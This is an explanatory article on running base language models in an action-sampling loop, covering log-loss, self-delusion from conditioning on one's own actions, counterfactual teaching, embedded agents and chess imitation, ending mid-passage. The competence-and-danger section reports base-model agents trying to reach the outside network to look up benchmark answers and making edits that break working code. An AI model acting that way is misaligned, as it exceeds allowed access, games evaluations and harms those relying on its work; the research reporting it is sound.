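# Sampling actions from a sequence model in a loop: competence and danger without further training

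## The loop, and what "without further training" means

A sequence model is a program that takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to every item that could come next. Large language models are the best-known kind. Their sequences are documents, and the items are tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model only predicts text, but a few lines of code can make it act by running it in a sampling loop. The code draws a continuation from the model's predictions, interprets it as an action such as a shell command or a chess move, carries it out, adds the result to the text, and draws the next continuation.

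How well does such a loop work if nobody has trained the model to act, and could it do serious harm? Both questions matter for much of modern AI, because nearly all of it is built on a predictor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in the field as ways of harnessing the results of training a predictor on a very large body of data. The formal version of the first question goes back at least to Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), who asked in *Shaking the foundations* whether a good predictive model of an expert can stand in for the expert, and concluded that in general it cannot.

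### Prediction, log-loss and sampling

Pretraining shows a model a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The measure of success is log-loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it put on "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.6 costs 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Do this for every token and average:

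log-loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(x(t) | x(1:t−1))

Here x(t) is the token at position t, x(1:t−1) is all the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that if the logarithms are base 2, the sum before averaging is the number of bits a compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions.

A model minimises its average log-loss by predicting the true frequencies. If "chocolate" comes next in six documents out of ten, the best prediction is 0.6. A model that put all its probability on "chocolate" would incur an infinite loss the first time somebody wrote "cheese". Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the whole mix of what people write, good and bad, in the proportions in which they write it.

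Predictors are improving fast. OpenAI has published the log-loss of 13 of its base models on its own held-out code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. Raschka cautions that this measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. Developers have tried to measure something closer to task success by scoring models on records of agents at work. For example, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports the loss on held-out runs by competent agents. But at NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) found in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that such measures did not reliably predict how well a model would do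 after its later training.

A program generates text from a predictor by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and 0.7 changes them to roughly 69, 26 and 5 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100 percent.

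### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has had only pretraining. Post-training is all the training that follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for one family of open models. The base model gets up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more selective "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion that teach it to handle long documents. Post-training has three parts: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when a checker scores them well.

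When someone types a request, a post-trained model answers it, whereas a base model continues the document. The most likely continuation of a question may be more questions, as on an exam sheet. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on another model, states that the early stages of training give broad predictive competence and knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave".

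### The loop step by step

An action is whatever the loop sends to its environment, and an observation is whatever comes back. A trajectory is the full record of both over one run. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The demonstrators are the people or programs whose recorded behaviour the model learned to predict.

The loop itself is short:

1. Put the task and the record so far into one text.
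2. Draw tokens from the model, appending each to the text, until they form a complete action.
3. Execute the action.
4. Append the observation.
5. Return to step 2, unless a stopping rule applies.

Ortega and colleagues write the central step as

a(t+1) ~ P( A(t+1) | a(1:t), o(1:t) )

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The next action is a(t+1), the actions so far are a(1:t), and the observations so far are o(1:t). When an action has more than one token, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

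The expression on the right also applies to passive prediction, where a bystander watches an expert and guesses the next move. The only difference is where a(1:t) came from. The bystander sees actions chosen by an expert, who may have known things the record leaves out, whereas in the loop the actions were randomly sampled from the model itself. Treating these samples as evidence of an expert's knowledge is the error called self-delusion.

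In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave base models software bugs to fix, without changing the models' weights. They formatted the task as a shell log in which each step has a heading for free-form thinking, then a command between one pair of tags, then its output between another. In their illustration, the first thinking section is a plan to find the relevant file, and the command is `find . -name "*.py" | grep models`. The program around the model runs the command and pastes in the result, two file names, one of which is `./tests/test_models.py`. The next thinking section is a plan to read the failing test, and the next command is `cat tests/test_models.py`. The run ends when the model writes a tag that submits its work, starts repeating itself, or reaches 30 steps.

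The program cuts the model off at the tag that closes each command. The loop depends on this because a base model has learned to predict whole logs, output included, and would otherwise carry on and invent a plausible list of files. The probability of a trajectory is therefore the product of the policy's probability for each action, which comes from the model, and the environment's probability for each observation, which comes from the world. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a product of this form for policies that depend only on the current state.

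The runs also depart slightly from the pure formula. Qin and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability.

### What the loop is easily confused with

Suppose that at some point in such a log, 60 percent of the demonstrators read the failing test, 30 percent edit the source code straight away and 10 percent give up. An accurate model sampled at temperature 1 takes these actions at the same rates, so it gives up at this point in one run in ten.

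Always taking the most likely action is a different policy from sampling. It reads the test every time and never gives up, and for a single step it is often an improvement. But programs usually apply the rule token by token, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely action. Suppose the model gives `cat` a probability of 0.4, followed by one of four equally likely file names, and gives `ls` as a complete command a probability of 0.3. The token-by-token rule picks `cat` and produces a command with probability 0.1, even though `ls` has probability 0.3.

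Planning uses the model's predictions of observations. A planner uses the model to predict what would probably follow each candidate action, scores the predicted results and picks the action with the best score. It might edit the source straight away because that edit has the best predicted result, even though only 30 percent of demonstrators do so. The sampling loop doesn't compare actions this way. The thinking part of a log may well weigh options, since people who write down their reasoning do that, but this weighing is also sampled text, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the action follows from it.

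Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of 60, 30 and 10. After each batch of runs, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more probable. In the sampling loop, a failed test affects later actions only because it is now in the text, and a new run starts with the model unchanged. Retraining counts as further training even without an explicit reward signal. For example, Douglas and colleagues also study retraining a predictive model on its own actions, which produces different results from the plain loop.

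### How much training is "further"?

Taken strictly, "without further training" means that no weights change after pretraining. This still allows a good deal of help from a prompt, a few worked examples, or a rule to try again, because none of these changes the weights.

Qin and colleagues used help of this kind and measured part of its effect. They opened each run with three steps from a post-trained model's trajectory, after checking that the steps did not give away the solution. They also allowed one hint when the model tried to submit before editing anything, and one when it repeated itself. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33 percent with the opening steps and 24 percent without them. MiMo-V2.5 solved 42 percent with them and 28 percent without. Most of the ability was therefore present without the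 opening steps, but they raised the scores substantially. They brought a little post-trained behaviour in through the prompt without changing any weights.

A base model may also have read a great many records of AI agents at work, because "pretraining" is commonly taken to include every stage before post-training, as it is in *APTBench* (2025), a set of tests for base models. According to Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, general pretraining text contains almost no such records, but their own midtraining recipe adds over a million agent trajectories. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to filter out what was already in its sources. Both companies' models have learned by next-token prediction up to that point, but a loop that works well with NVIDIA's model would be much weaker evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary human text.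 A score for a loop "without further training" therefore means little unless we know what was in the prompt and the training corpus.

### Competence and danger

Competence is the loop's rate of success on tasks, such as the share of bugs it fixes or games it wins. Danger is the chance that running the loop causes serious harm. Harm can happen by accident, as when a mistyped command wipes a disk, or by imitation, if the text so far reads like an intruder's session and the model continues it. The loop's actions can also combine to pursue a goal that people would want to stop it from reaching. Pursuing such a goal requires some competence, but causing an accident doesn't.

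A loop can be competent and harmless. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a chess Grandmaster's moves and can therefore play chess. They add that predicting a capable expert usually does not produce an equally capable agent, but the player may still be strong. If it can only make legal chess moves, the worst it can do is lose. It is safe because its actions are limited, so we can't infer from this example what the same method would do with access to a shell.

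A loop can also be both incompetent and dangerous. In 300 runs of the Qwen model just mentioned, Qin and colleagues counted 128 that ended in a real but unsuccessful change to the code, and 44 of those also broke something that had worked before. In a test environment this does no harm. If the same loop had permission to change a hospital's dosing software with nobody checking, runs like those 44 could harm patients even though they failed at their task.

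Unwanted actions also don't necessarily increase with skill. The same researchers searched 4,000 trajectories per model for attempts to reach the outside network, where a model might look up the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved about 7 percent of its tasks and made such attempts in 86 trajectories, while MiMo-V2.5 solved about 38 percent and made them in 9. Judging danger by success rate would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order. However, looking up an answer is far from serious harm, and six models are too few to establish a trend.

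Danger can also take more testing to measure than competence. Competence is an average, which a few hundred runs estimate well, but danger can come from a rare run. If one run in a thousand does something disastrous, a test of 300 runs would miss it about 74 percent of the time, while a company that ran the loop a thousand times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

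## Treating one's own actions as evidence

Ortega and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate predictor can be subject to self-delusion, in which a loop treats its own sampled actions as evidence of what an expert knows.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from driving. Human drivers know the weather forecast and slow down when it warns of ice, even where they can't see any. Recordings of their trips contain the speeds and the view of the road, but not the forecast. A model trained on the recordings learns that fast driving is a sign of a dry road, which is true of the recordings. When the model drives, it has no forecast, so it samples a speed. If that speed is high, it enters the record, the model treats it as evidence that there is no ice, and the car keeps going fast.

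The general argument goes like this:

1. Demonstrators act on information that the record leaves out, such as a forecast, a private conversation or years of experience.
2. A model that predicts them well learns to infer this information from their actions. A bystander ought to do the same.
3. In the loop, the model's own samples stand where the demonstrators' actions used to stand, and the model draws the same inferences from them.
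4. Nobody who had the information chose those samples, so the inferences have no basis. Later actions depend on them anyway.

Douglas and colleagues point out that a model can make this error even when it predicts its data well, so a larger model or more data of the same kind would not help. Ortega and Braun described the error in 2010, before large language models existed.

### The prize and the frog

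The smallest example in Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, with P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. The model learns from records that include which box the expert opened, a, and what was inside, o, but not θ.

The model predicts well when it only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2 of containing the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being there, and it is always correct.

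Then the loop plays. The model still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the program in effect flips a coin, and say it picks box 1. The model applies what it learned from the expert:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and therefore P(prize | a = 1) = 1

If the coin had picked box 2, the model would have predicted a prize there with the same certainty, although the real chance of a prize is 1/2.

The remedy uses a distinction from the mathematics of causation. Conditioning on an action means updating on it as evidence, including evidence about what caused it. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the action from outside. It is then evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes. Since a coin flip knows nothing about the boxes, the loop's choice is an intervention, and it leaves the probabilities of θ where they were:

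P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2, and therefore P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

If the loop can see θ before it chooses, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action has nothing left to reveal.

To intervene correctly, we have to know what causes what. Suppose the player chooses first and a host then puts the prize in the chosen box. Choosing box 1 now causes the prize to be there, and Ortega and colleagues show that with the causal order reversed, P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is 1. Yet records of this game and of the expert's game would look identical, with the prize always in the opened box, so a model could not tell from any number of them which game it is in.

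### One pull of a five-armed bandit

In longer tasks the loop also gets feedback, which might be expected to correct the error. Whether it does depends on how the evidence from the feedback compares with the false evidence from the actions. Here are the two posteriors, the probabilities of θ after one action and one observation (∝ means "proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

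P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The formulas differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The term belongs in the formula if such an expert chose the action, but it should be omitted if the loop chose the action without access to θ, because the action was then equally likely whatever θ was and provides no evidence about it.

Ortega and colleagues test this on a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with different chances of paying. Of their five arms, the best pays 75 percent of the time and the others pay 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. The loop is given all these numbers but not which arm is best, so each arm starts with a 0.20 probability of being the best.

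Suppose the loop pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Under conditioning, the hypothesis that arm 3 is best gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030, and each of the other four hypotheses gets 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. After dividing by the total, the probability that arm 3 is best is 0.030 / 0.090 = 0.33, up from 0.20 even though the pull failed.

Treating the action as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, so arm 3's probability falls to 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08.

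The next action depends on these probabilities. The loop imitates an expert who pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time. Under conditioning, it therefore pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.27. Under intervening, the probability is about 0.14.

The error then compounds. Compared with any other arm, choosing arm 3 counts as six-to-one evidence that it is the best, and the failure counts as three-to-one evidence against, so each failed pull still doubles the odds in its favour. After four failures in a row on arm 3, the probability that it is the best arm is 0.80 under conditioning and 0.003 under intervention.

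Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds under each rule. Arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. Under conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run and collected five rewards. In another, it switched between arms 1 and 2 and then stayed on arm 1, which happened to be right. In the third, it pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 once. Under intervening, it tried at least four arms in every run and ended up mostly on arm 1.

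However, the printed conditioning runs look too repetitive for the stated settings. Even if the loop assigned probability 1 to one arm being best, it would pull that arm with a probability of only 0.6, because that is what the expert does. The run with nineteen pulls of arm 3 ends with eighteen of them in a row, which should happen at most about once in 10,000 runs. The runs therefore probably exaggerate the size of the effect, but its direction is well supported. Vuorio and colleagues ran the same bandit and also found that conditioning tends to repeat its own actions, while intervening approaches the expert's behaviour.

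Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, mapped where the failure occurs. They varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong, and checked whether the loop was still making more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 rounds. Intervening matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information, but conditioning did so only in some settings, and a slight change in either error rate could flip the result. Where conditioning failed, the loop picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in one run out of five.

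They also found that conditioning tolerates a wider range of feedback noise when the expert makes more mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the expert pulled the best arm only 40 percent of the time and each other arm 15 percent, a choice would favour an arm by only 2.7 to one, and a failure, which counts three to one against the arm, would outweigh it. So the better informed and more consistent the demonstrators are, the more misleading the loop's own actions become.

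Engineers had seen the same behaviour in self-driving cars well before the theory. Swamy and colleagues list reports of imitation-trained driving systems that repeat their previous steering, braking or acceleration command. Some of these cases may have a different cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates Ortega's error from "causal confusion", and gives the example of an imitator that sees the car's own brake light. The light is usually on while a driver keeps braking, so the imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on. Ortega's analysis explicitly models a hidden cause, whereas most work on causal confusion doesn't. In the brake-light case, the road hazard that explains the braking may be in plain view, but the imitator relies on the wrong cue.

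### Thompson sampling

For the bandit, the correct rule for the loop's next action is

P(a(t+1) | do(a(1:t)), o(1:t)) = Σ P(a(t+1) | θ) × P(θ | do(a(1:t)), o(1:t))

where the sum runs over all values of θ. It says to average the expert's behaviour over everything θ might be, weighted by the evidence from observations only.

Instead of computing the sum, a program can draw one value of θ from the posterior and act for one step as an expert who knew that value would. After the failed pull of arm 3, it would draw arm 3 as the best arm with probability 0.08 and each of the other arms with probability 0.23, and then pull as the expert would. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for balancing the use of current knowledge against learning more. Ortega and colleagues derive the method, which is usually presented as a heuristic, from the requirement to imitate an expert without the expert's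 information. Under broad conditions, the resulting policy converges to the expert's.

Sampling from the plain loop's predictions is also equivalent to drawing a value of θ and acting on it. But the loop then treats the action as evidence for that value.

Thompson sampling isn't necessarily the best strategy. Vuorio and colleagues note that it may not identify θ as fast as possible, because doing so can require deliberate exploration. It also copies the expert's mistakes, so in this bandit it keeps pulling worse arms 40 percent of the time after it has found the best one.

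### Training a model to intervene

A neural network gives us P(next item | items so far) and no separate formula for P(o | θ, a) from which we could strike out a term. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose changing the training instead, with a method they call counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert on hand while the model learns:

1. Draw a value of θ, show it to the expert and hide it from the model.
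2. Have the model give a probability to each action the expert might take now, and sample an action from those probabilities.
3. Ask the expert what it would do at this point, and penalise the model by the log-loss on the expert's answer.
4. Discard the expert's answer, carry out the model's own action, and continue from there.

The model learns to predict observations in the ordinary way, from what actually happens.

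The bandit shows why this works. In training runs where the model pulled arm 3 and got nothing, arm 3 is the best arm only 8 percent of the time, because the model chose without knowing θ. The expert's answer at that point is "arm 3" in 14 percent of these runs. Log-loss pushes the model towards that frequency, which is the correct one when the model's own actions are treated as interventions. In recordings where an expert pulled arm 3 and got nothing, the expert pulls arm 3 again 27 percent of the time. A model trained on these recordings learns 27 percent, which is correct only for predicting what experts do.

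Swamy and colleagues show that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an older algorithm called FORWARD, in which an expert also corrects the learner in situations that the learner's own actions led to. The better-known algorithm DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") is similar, but its inventors designed it for a different problem, in which the learner drifts into situations that the expert never encountered and so has no examples to copy. Ortega and colleagues stress that when some information is hidden, even a learner that predicts the expert's actions exactly needs the expert's corrections.

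Language models add a complication because either the model or a user may produce any given word. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token from the user and the same token from the model as two different symbols. With two possible tokens there are 8 texts of length three, but 64 once each token also records who produced it, and the model would have to learn the right continuation for each. Labelling the tokens is also not enough on its own, because if the training records label the actions of informed experts as "agent", the model will learn to treat anything with that label as informed.

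### Why recordings are not enough

Base models learn from recordings, and counterfactual teaching doesn't work with recordings because nobody can ask the author of an old web page what they would have written after the model's last sentence.

Suppose a recording starts with the expert pulling arm 2. We can penalise the model according to the probability it gave arm 2. If the model then samples arm 3 as its own action, the recording is of no further use, because it contains only what followed arm 2. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 would bring the bias back, because an expert made that recording too. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60 percent of the recordings that start with it, but the right figure for a model that picked it blindly is 20 percent. More recordings wouldn't help, since 60 percent is the true figure in a data set of any size. Ortega and colleagues called the problem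 open and said that solving it would require assumptions about the hidden cause.

Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings do suffice under strong assumptions. The hidden cause must stay fixed within each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and including every action in every situation infinitely often. We can then measure from each recording how the world responded and how the expert behaved. The imitator compares its experience so far with how each recorded world responded, and follows the experts from the worlds that fit best. In the bandit, a long enough recording shows which arm pays 75 percent of the time, so it reveals θ. For finite data, they instead let the imitator explore the environment, train a second model on the results to infer the hidden cause, and use that model to fill in what the demonstrations left out.

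Other researchers have tried different assumptions. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) assumes that each hidden cause affects actions for only a limited number of steps. Its method searches the history for earlier states that can serve as instruments, which are variables that carry information about the imitator's inputs but not about the hidden cause. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning from demonstrations together with a causal diagram, which somebody has to supply, and it is hard to see who could do that for the whole web. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), each variable that the expert observed but the imitator cannot becomes another hidden cause, so the problem gets harder with every difference between what demonstrators and imitators can see.

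### How large the error is in practice

The error occurs only when the demonstrators acted on something that is missing from the record. Otherwise, their actions provide no further information, and the plain loop is correct. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole position.

Even with a hidden cause, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when observations are informative. Suppose their bandit is changed so that the best arm gives a reward 99 percent of the time and the others 1 percent. After one failed pull of arm 3, the probability that it is the best arm is 0.015 under conditioning and 0.003 under intervening. The chance of pulling it again is nearly the same, at 10.7 percent under conditioning and 10.1 percent under intervening. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the error is large when the expert is consistent and the world is noisy, or when the hidden information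 always affects the expert's behaviour but only occasionally shows up in the results.

Fixing a software bug is probably closer to the informative end. A programmer who knows a project well opens the right file at once, and a loop that imitates the programmer may open the wrong one just as readily. But the shell then prints the file's contents, and the tests still fail. Answering a question from memory offers no such check. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that can't identify a research paper's author samples the name "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in later sentences.

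In the notation of Ortega and colleagues, if a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second, then

P(x(4) | x(1), x(2), x(3)) ≠ P(x(4) | x(1), do(x(2)), x(3))

They add that if people publish such text and developers train on it, the next model's training data will appear to confirm the previous model's guesses.

This analysis is about an ideal predictor of informed demonstrators. It shows what would happen in the loop if prediction were accurate, but it doesn't measure how much of any real model's failure comes from this error.

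### When an action really is evidence

Treating an action as an intervention means inferring nothing about its causes from it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this discards too much, because an agent is part of the world and other parts of the world may resemble it.

The main example is the prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the copy's choice fixed. If it gives probability p to the copy cooperating, it expects 2p points from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. The copy reasons identically, and they get 1 point each. An agent that conditions on its choice expects the copy to choose the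 same, so it expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Philosophers call the intervening approach causal decision theory and the conditioning approach evidential decision theory, and have argued over such cases for decades.

Exact copies are an extreme case of what Meulemans and colleagues call functional similarity. Agents can be functionally similar because they share an origin, as when many AI agents run on one base model, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem.

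The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the games have different causal structures. The location of the prize causes the expert's choice of box but not the loop's, so the loop's action carries no information about the prize, and a rule that conditions on it gets the location wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program causes both players' choices, so a sampled action can be evidence about the model's own tendencies and therefore about other copies of it. A rule that always treats actions as interventions ignores that evidence.

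Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because existing models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" hold hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations, and the agent updates on both.

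A condition called the grain of truth protects such an agent from self-delusion. The agent's hypotheses must include the universe it is actually in, with a prior probability above zero. That universe contains the agent itself, including its ignorance. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1.

The model in the frog example violates the condition because it gives probability only to universes where the player knows where the prize is. Suppose instead that one demonstrator in five didn't know and opened a box at random. After the loop opens box 1, the model gives a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 that the prize is there, which is still far too high. But if a frog jumps out, only an ignorant player could have produced the record, and if the same player goes on to another round, the model will treat the next choice as a guess. The web contains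 many examples of people who don't know what they are doing, so a language model may recover in this way once its observations expose a mistake.

The condition is very hard to meet in full. An agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, and those hypotheses must include one that matches this behaviour exactly. Adding a missing hypothesis changes the behaviour, which may then require another hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with mathematical constructions that no computer can run, and they write that any practical approximation, including neural networks, will likely violate the condition.

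Conditioning can also trap an agent that plans. An agent might start out believing that departing from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It would then never depart from that behaviour, and so never find out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs would lock an agent into that policy.

### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

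The theory behind these agents starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches exhaustively for the plan with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world, so it never takes them as evidence.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions. It keeps separate hypotheses about the environment and about its own policy, updating the first only on observations and the second only on its actions. It can therefore learn what it tends to do without drawing conclusions about the world from it, which avoids self-delusion but also prevents it from learning anything about similar agents. At each step it picks the action with the best predicted result,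 assuming it will then act as it predicts. Catt and colleagues prove that its performance converges to AIXI's if its real policy is among its hypotheses and its predictions aren't too inaccurate when it considers unusual actions. An approximate version beat an approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and equalled it in the other two.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, which uses one set of hypotheses for the whole interleaved sequence of actions and observations. Of the theoretical agents, it is the one whose predictions most resemble a language model's. Its hypotheses are all, roughly speaking, computable, but its planning is not, so its hypotheses don't include the true source of its actions and the grain-of-truth condition fails. Because they could find no useful guarantee about what such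 an agent would do, they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses its actions.

They then consider about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and the environment returns the same digit. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. No computer program could generate that sequence, and its strangeness makes the predictor fail on the environment's digits, even though they are trivial to predict.

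The failure depends on the fact that the predictor's probabilities for the next item can sum to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If we rescale the probabilities to sum to one, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary chooses the actions. It is not known whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that joint AIXI might never choose actions that cause the failure, so their negative result doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

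Both papers on joint prediction study agents that plan, whereas the plain loop only samples. The loop's actions come from its own predictions, so it is poorly described as an adversary. The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues holds for any policy, including a sampling loop, if the loop's model meets the grain-of-truth condition. Such a loop would come to predict the results of its own actions correctly, but nothing in it would make actions with better results more likely.

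## Typical behaviour, best behaviour and conditioning on success

A sampling loop reproduces what its demonstrators typically did, so it can perform well below the best that the same model could do. Chess is a good place to measure this gap because games have winners and players have ratings.

### How a chess model estimates skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the moves of 16 million chess games from Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the rules.

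Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to tell whether a player's Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time with the larger model's activations, compared with 69.3 percent with those of an untrained network of the same design. The model had learned to estimate skill, presumably because weak and strong players move differently and knowing a player's skill helps predict their moves.

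This estimate can make the loop perform worse. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 Elo, the larger model scored 69.6 percent from the normal starting position, counting a draw as half a win. When every game began with 20 random moves, it scored only 16.7 percent, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill. Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added a small multiple of the difference to the activations during play. This raised the score after random openings to 43.2 percent. The model had therefore kept much of the lost strength, but predicting weak players accurately didn't require using it.

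From the normal starting position, the same change raised the score only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Karvonen suggests that the gain was small because the players in the training games, whose average rating was 1690, were stronger than the model, so predicting their moves already required all its skill. If that is right, sampling leaves ability unused mainly when a model could outplay the people it is predicting, which should become more common as models improve.

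### Outplaying the demonstrators by majority vote

Suppose every chess position has ten legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and another player does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55 percent of the time. An accurate model of the pair gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 in every position, and each other move 0.05. A loop that samples from this model at temperature 1 also finds the best move 55 percent of the time, but a loop that always takes the most likely move plays perfectly.

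Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. They assume that all the players face the same positions and that a randomly chosen player supplies each recorded move. With k players, an accurate model learns the average of their move probabilities:

P(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ P(move | position, player i)

At temperature 1, the expected score of a model that imitates a group of players is the average of their scores, so it can't be higher than the best player's. If always choosing the most likely move would beat the best player, a low enough temperature will too. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, in which the good move wins if the players agree on it and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The model can also outscore a single player who makes random mistakes, because a low temperature can filter them out.

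The assumption that everyone faces the same positions matters, because if the opening specialist had recorded only openings and the endgame specialist only endgames, plain sampling would already play better than either.

A vote makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. If 60 percent of them fall into a trap, the model falls into it 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperatures near zero.

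To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not outplay its demonstrators. They hypothesise that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions vary less in the data sets with higher rating limits. This is weak evidence, since stronger players would also agree more if they found the same good moves more often.

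Most of the improvement came from a few positions, where avoiding one blunder can decide a game. By Stockfish's estimate, playing at a temperature of 0.001 instead of 1 raised the 1000-limit model's chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have shown only that low-temperature sampling removes errors, not that it discovers solutions no human expert would find.

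### Sharpening whole answers

Temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the probabilities of whole answers instead. They raise the probability of each complete answer x to a power α, greater than 1, and rescale:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. They call this the power distribution. The shell example from the first section, where `cat` had a probability of 0.4 split equally among four file names and `ls` had 0.3, shows how it differs from a low temperature. With α = 4, the corresponding temperature is 1/4, and it makes `cat` about three times as likely as `ls` (0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴). The power distribution compares whole commands, four with a weight of 0.1⁴ each and one with a weight of 0.3⁴, so `ls` becomes about 20 times as likely as all the `cat` commands together.

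No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible long answers, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a standard random search called Metropolis–Hastings:

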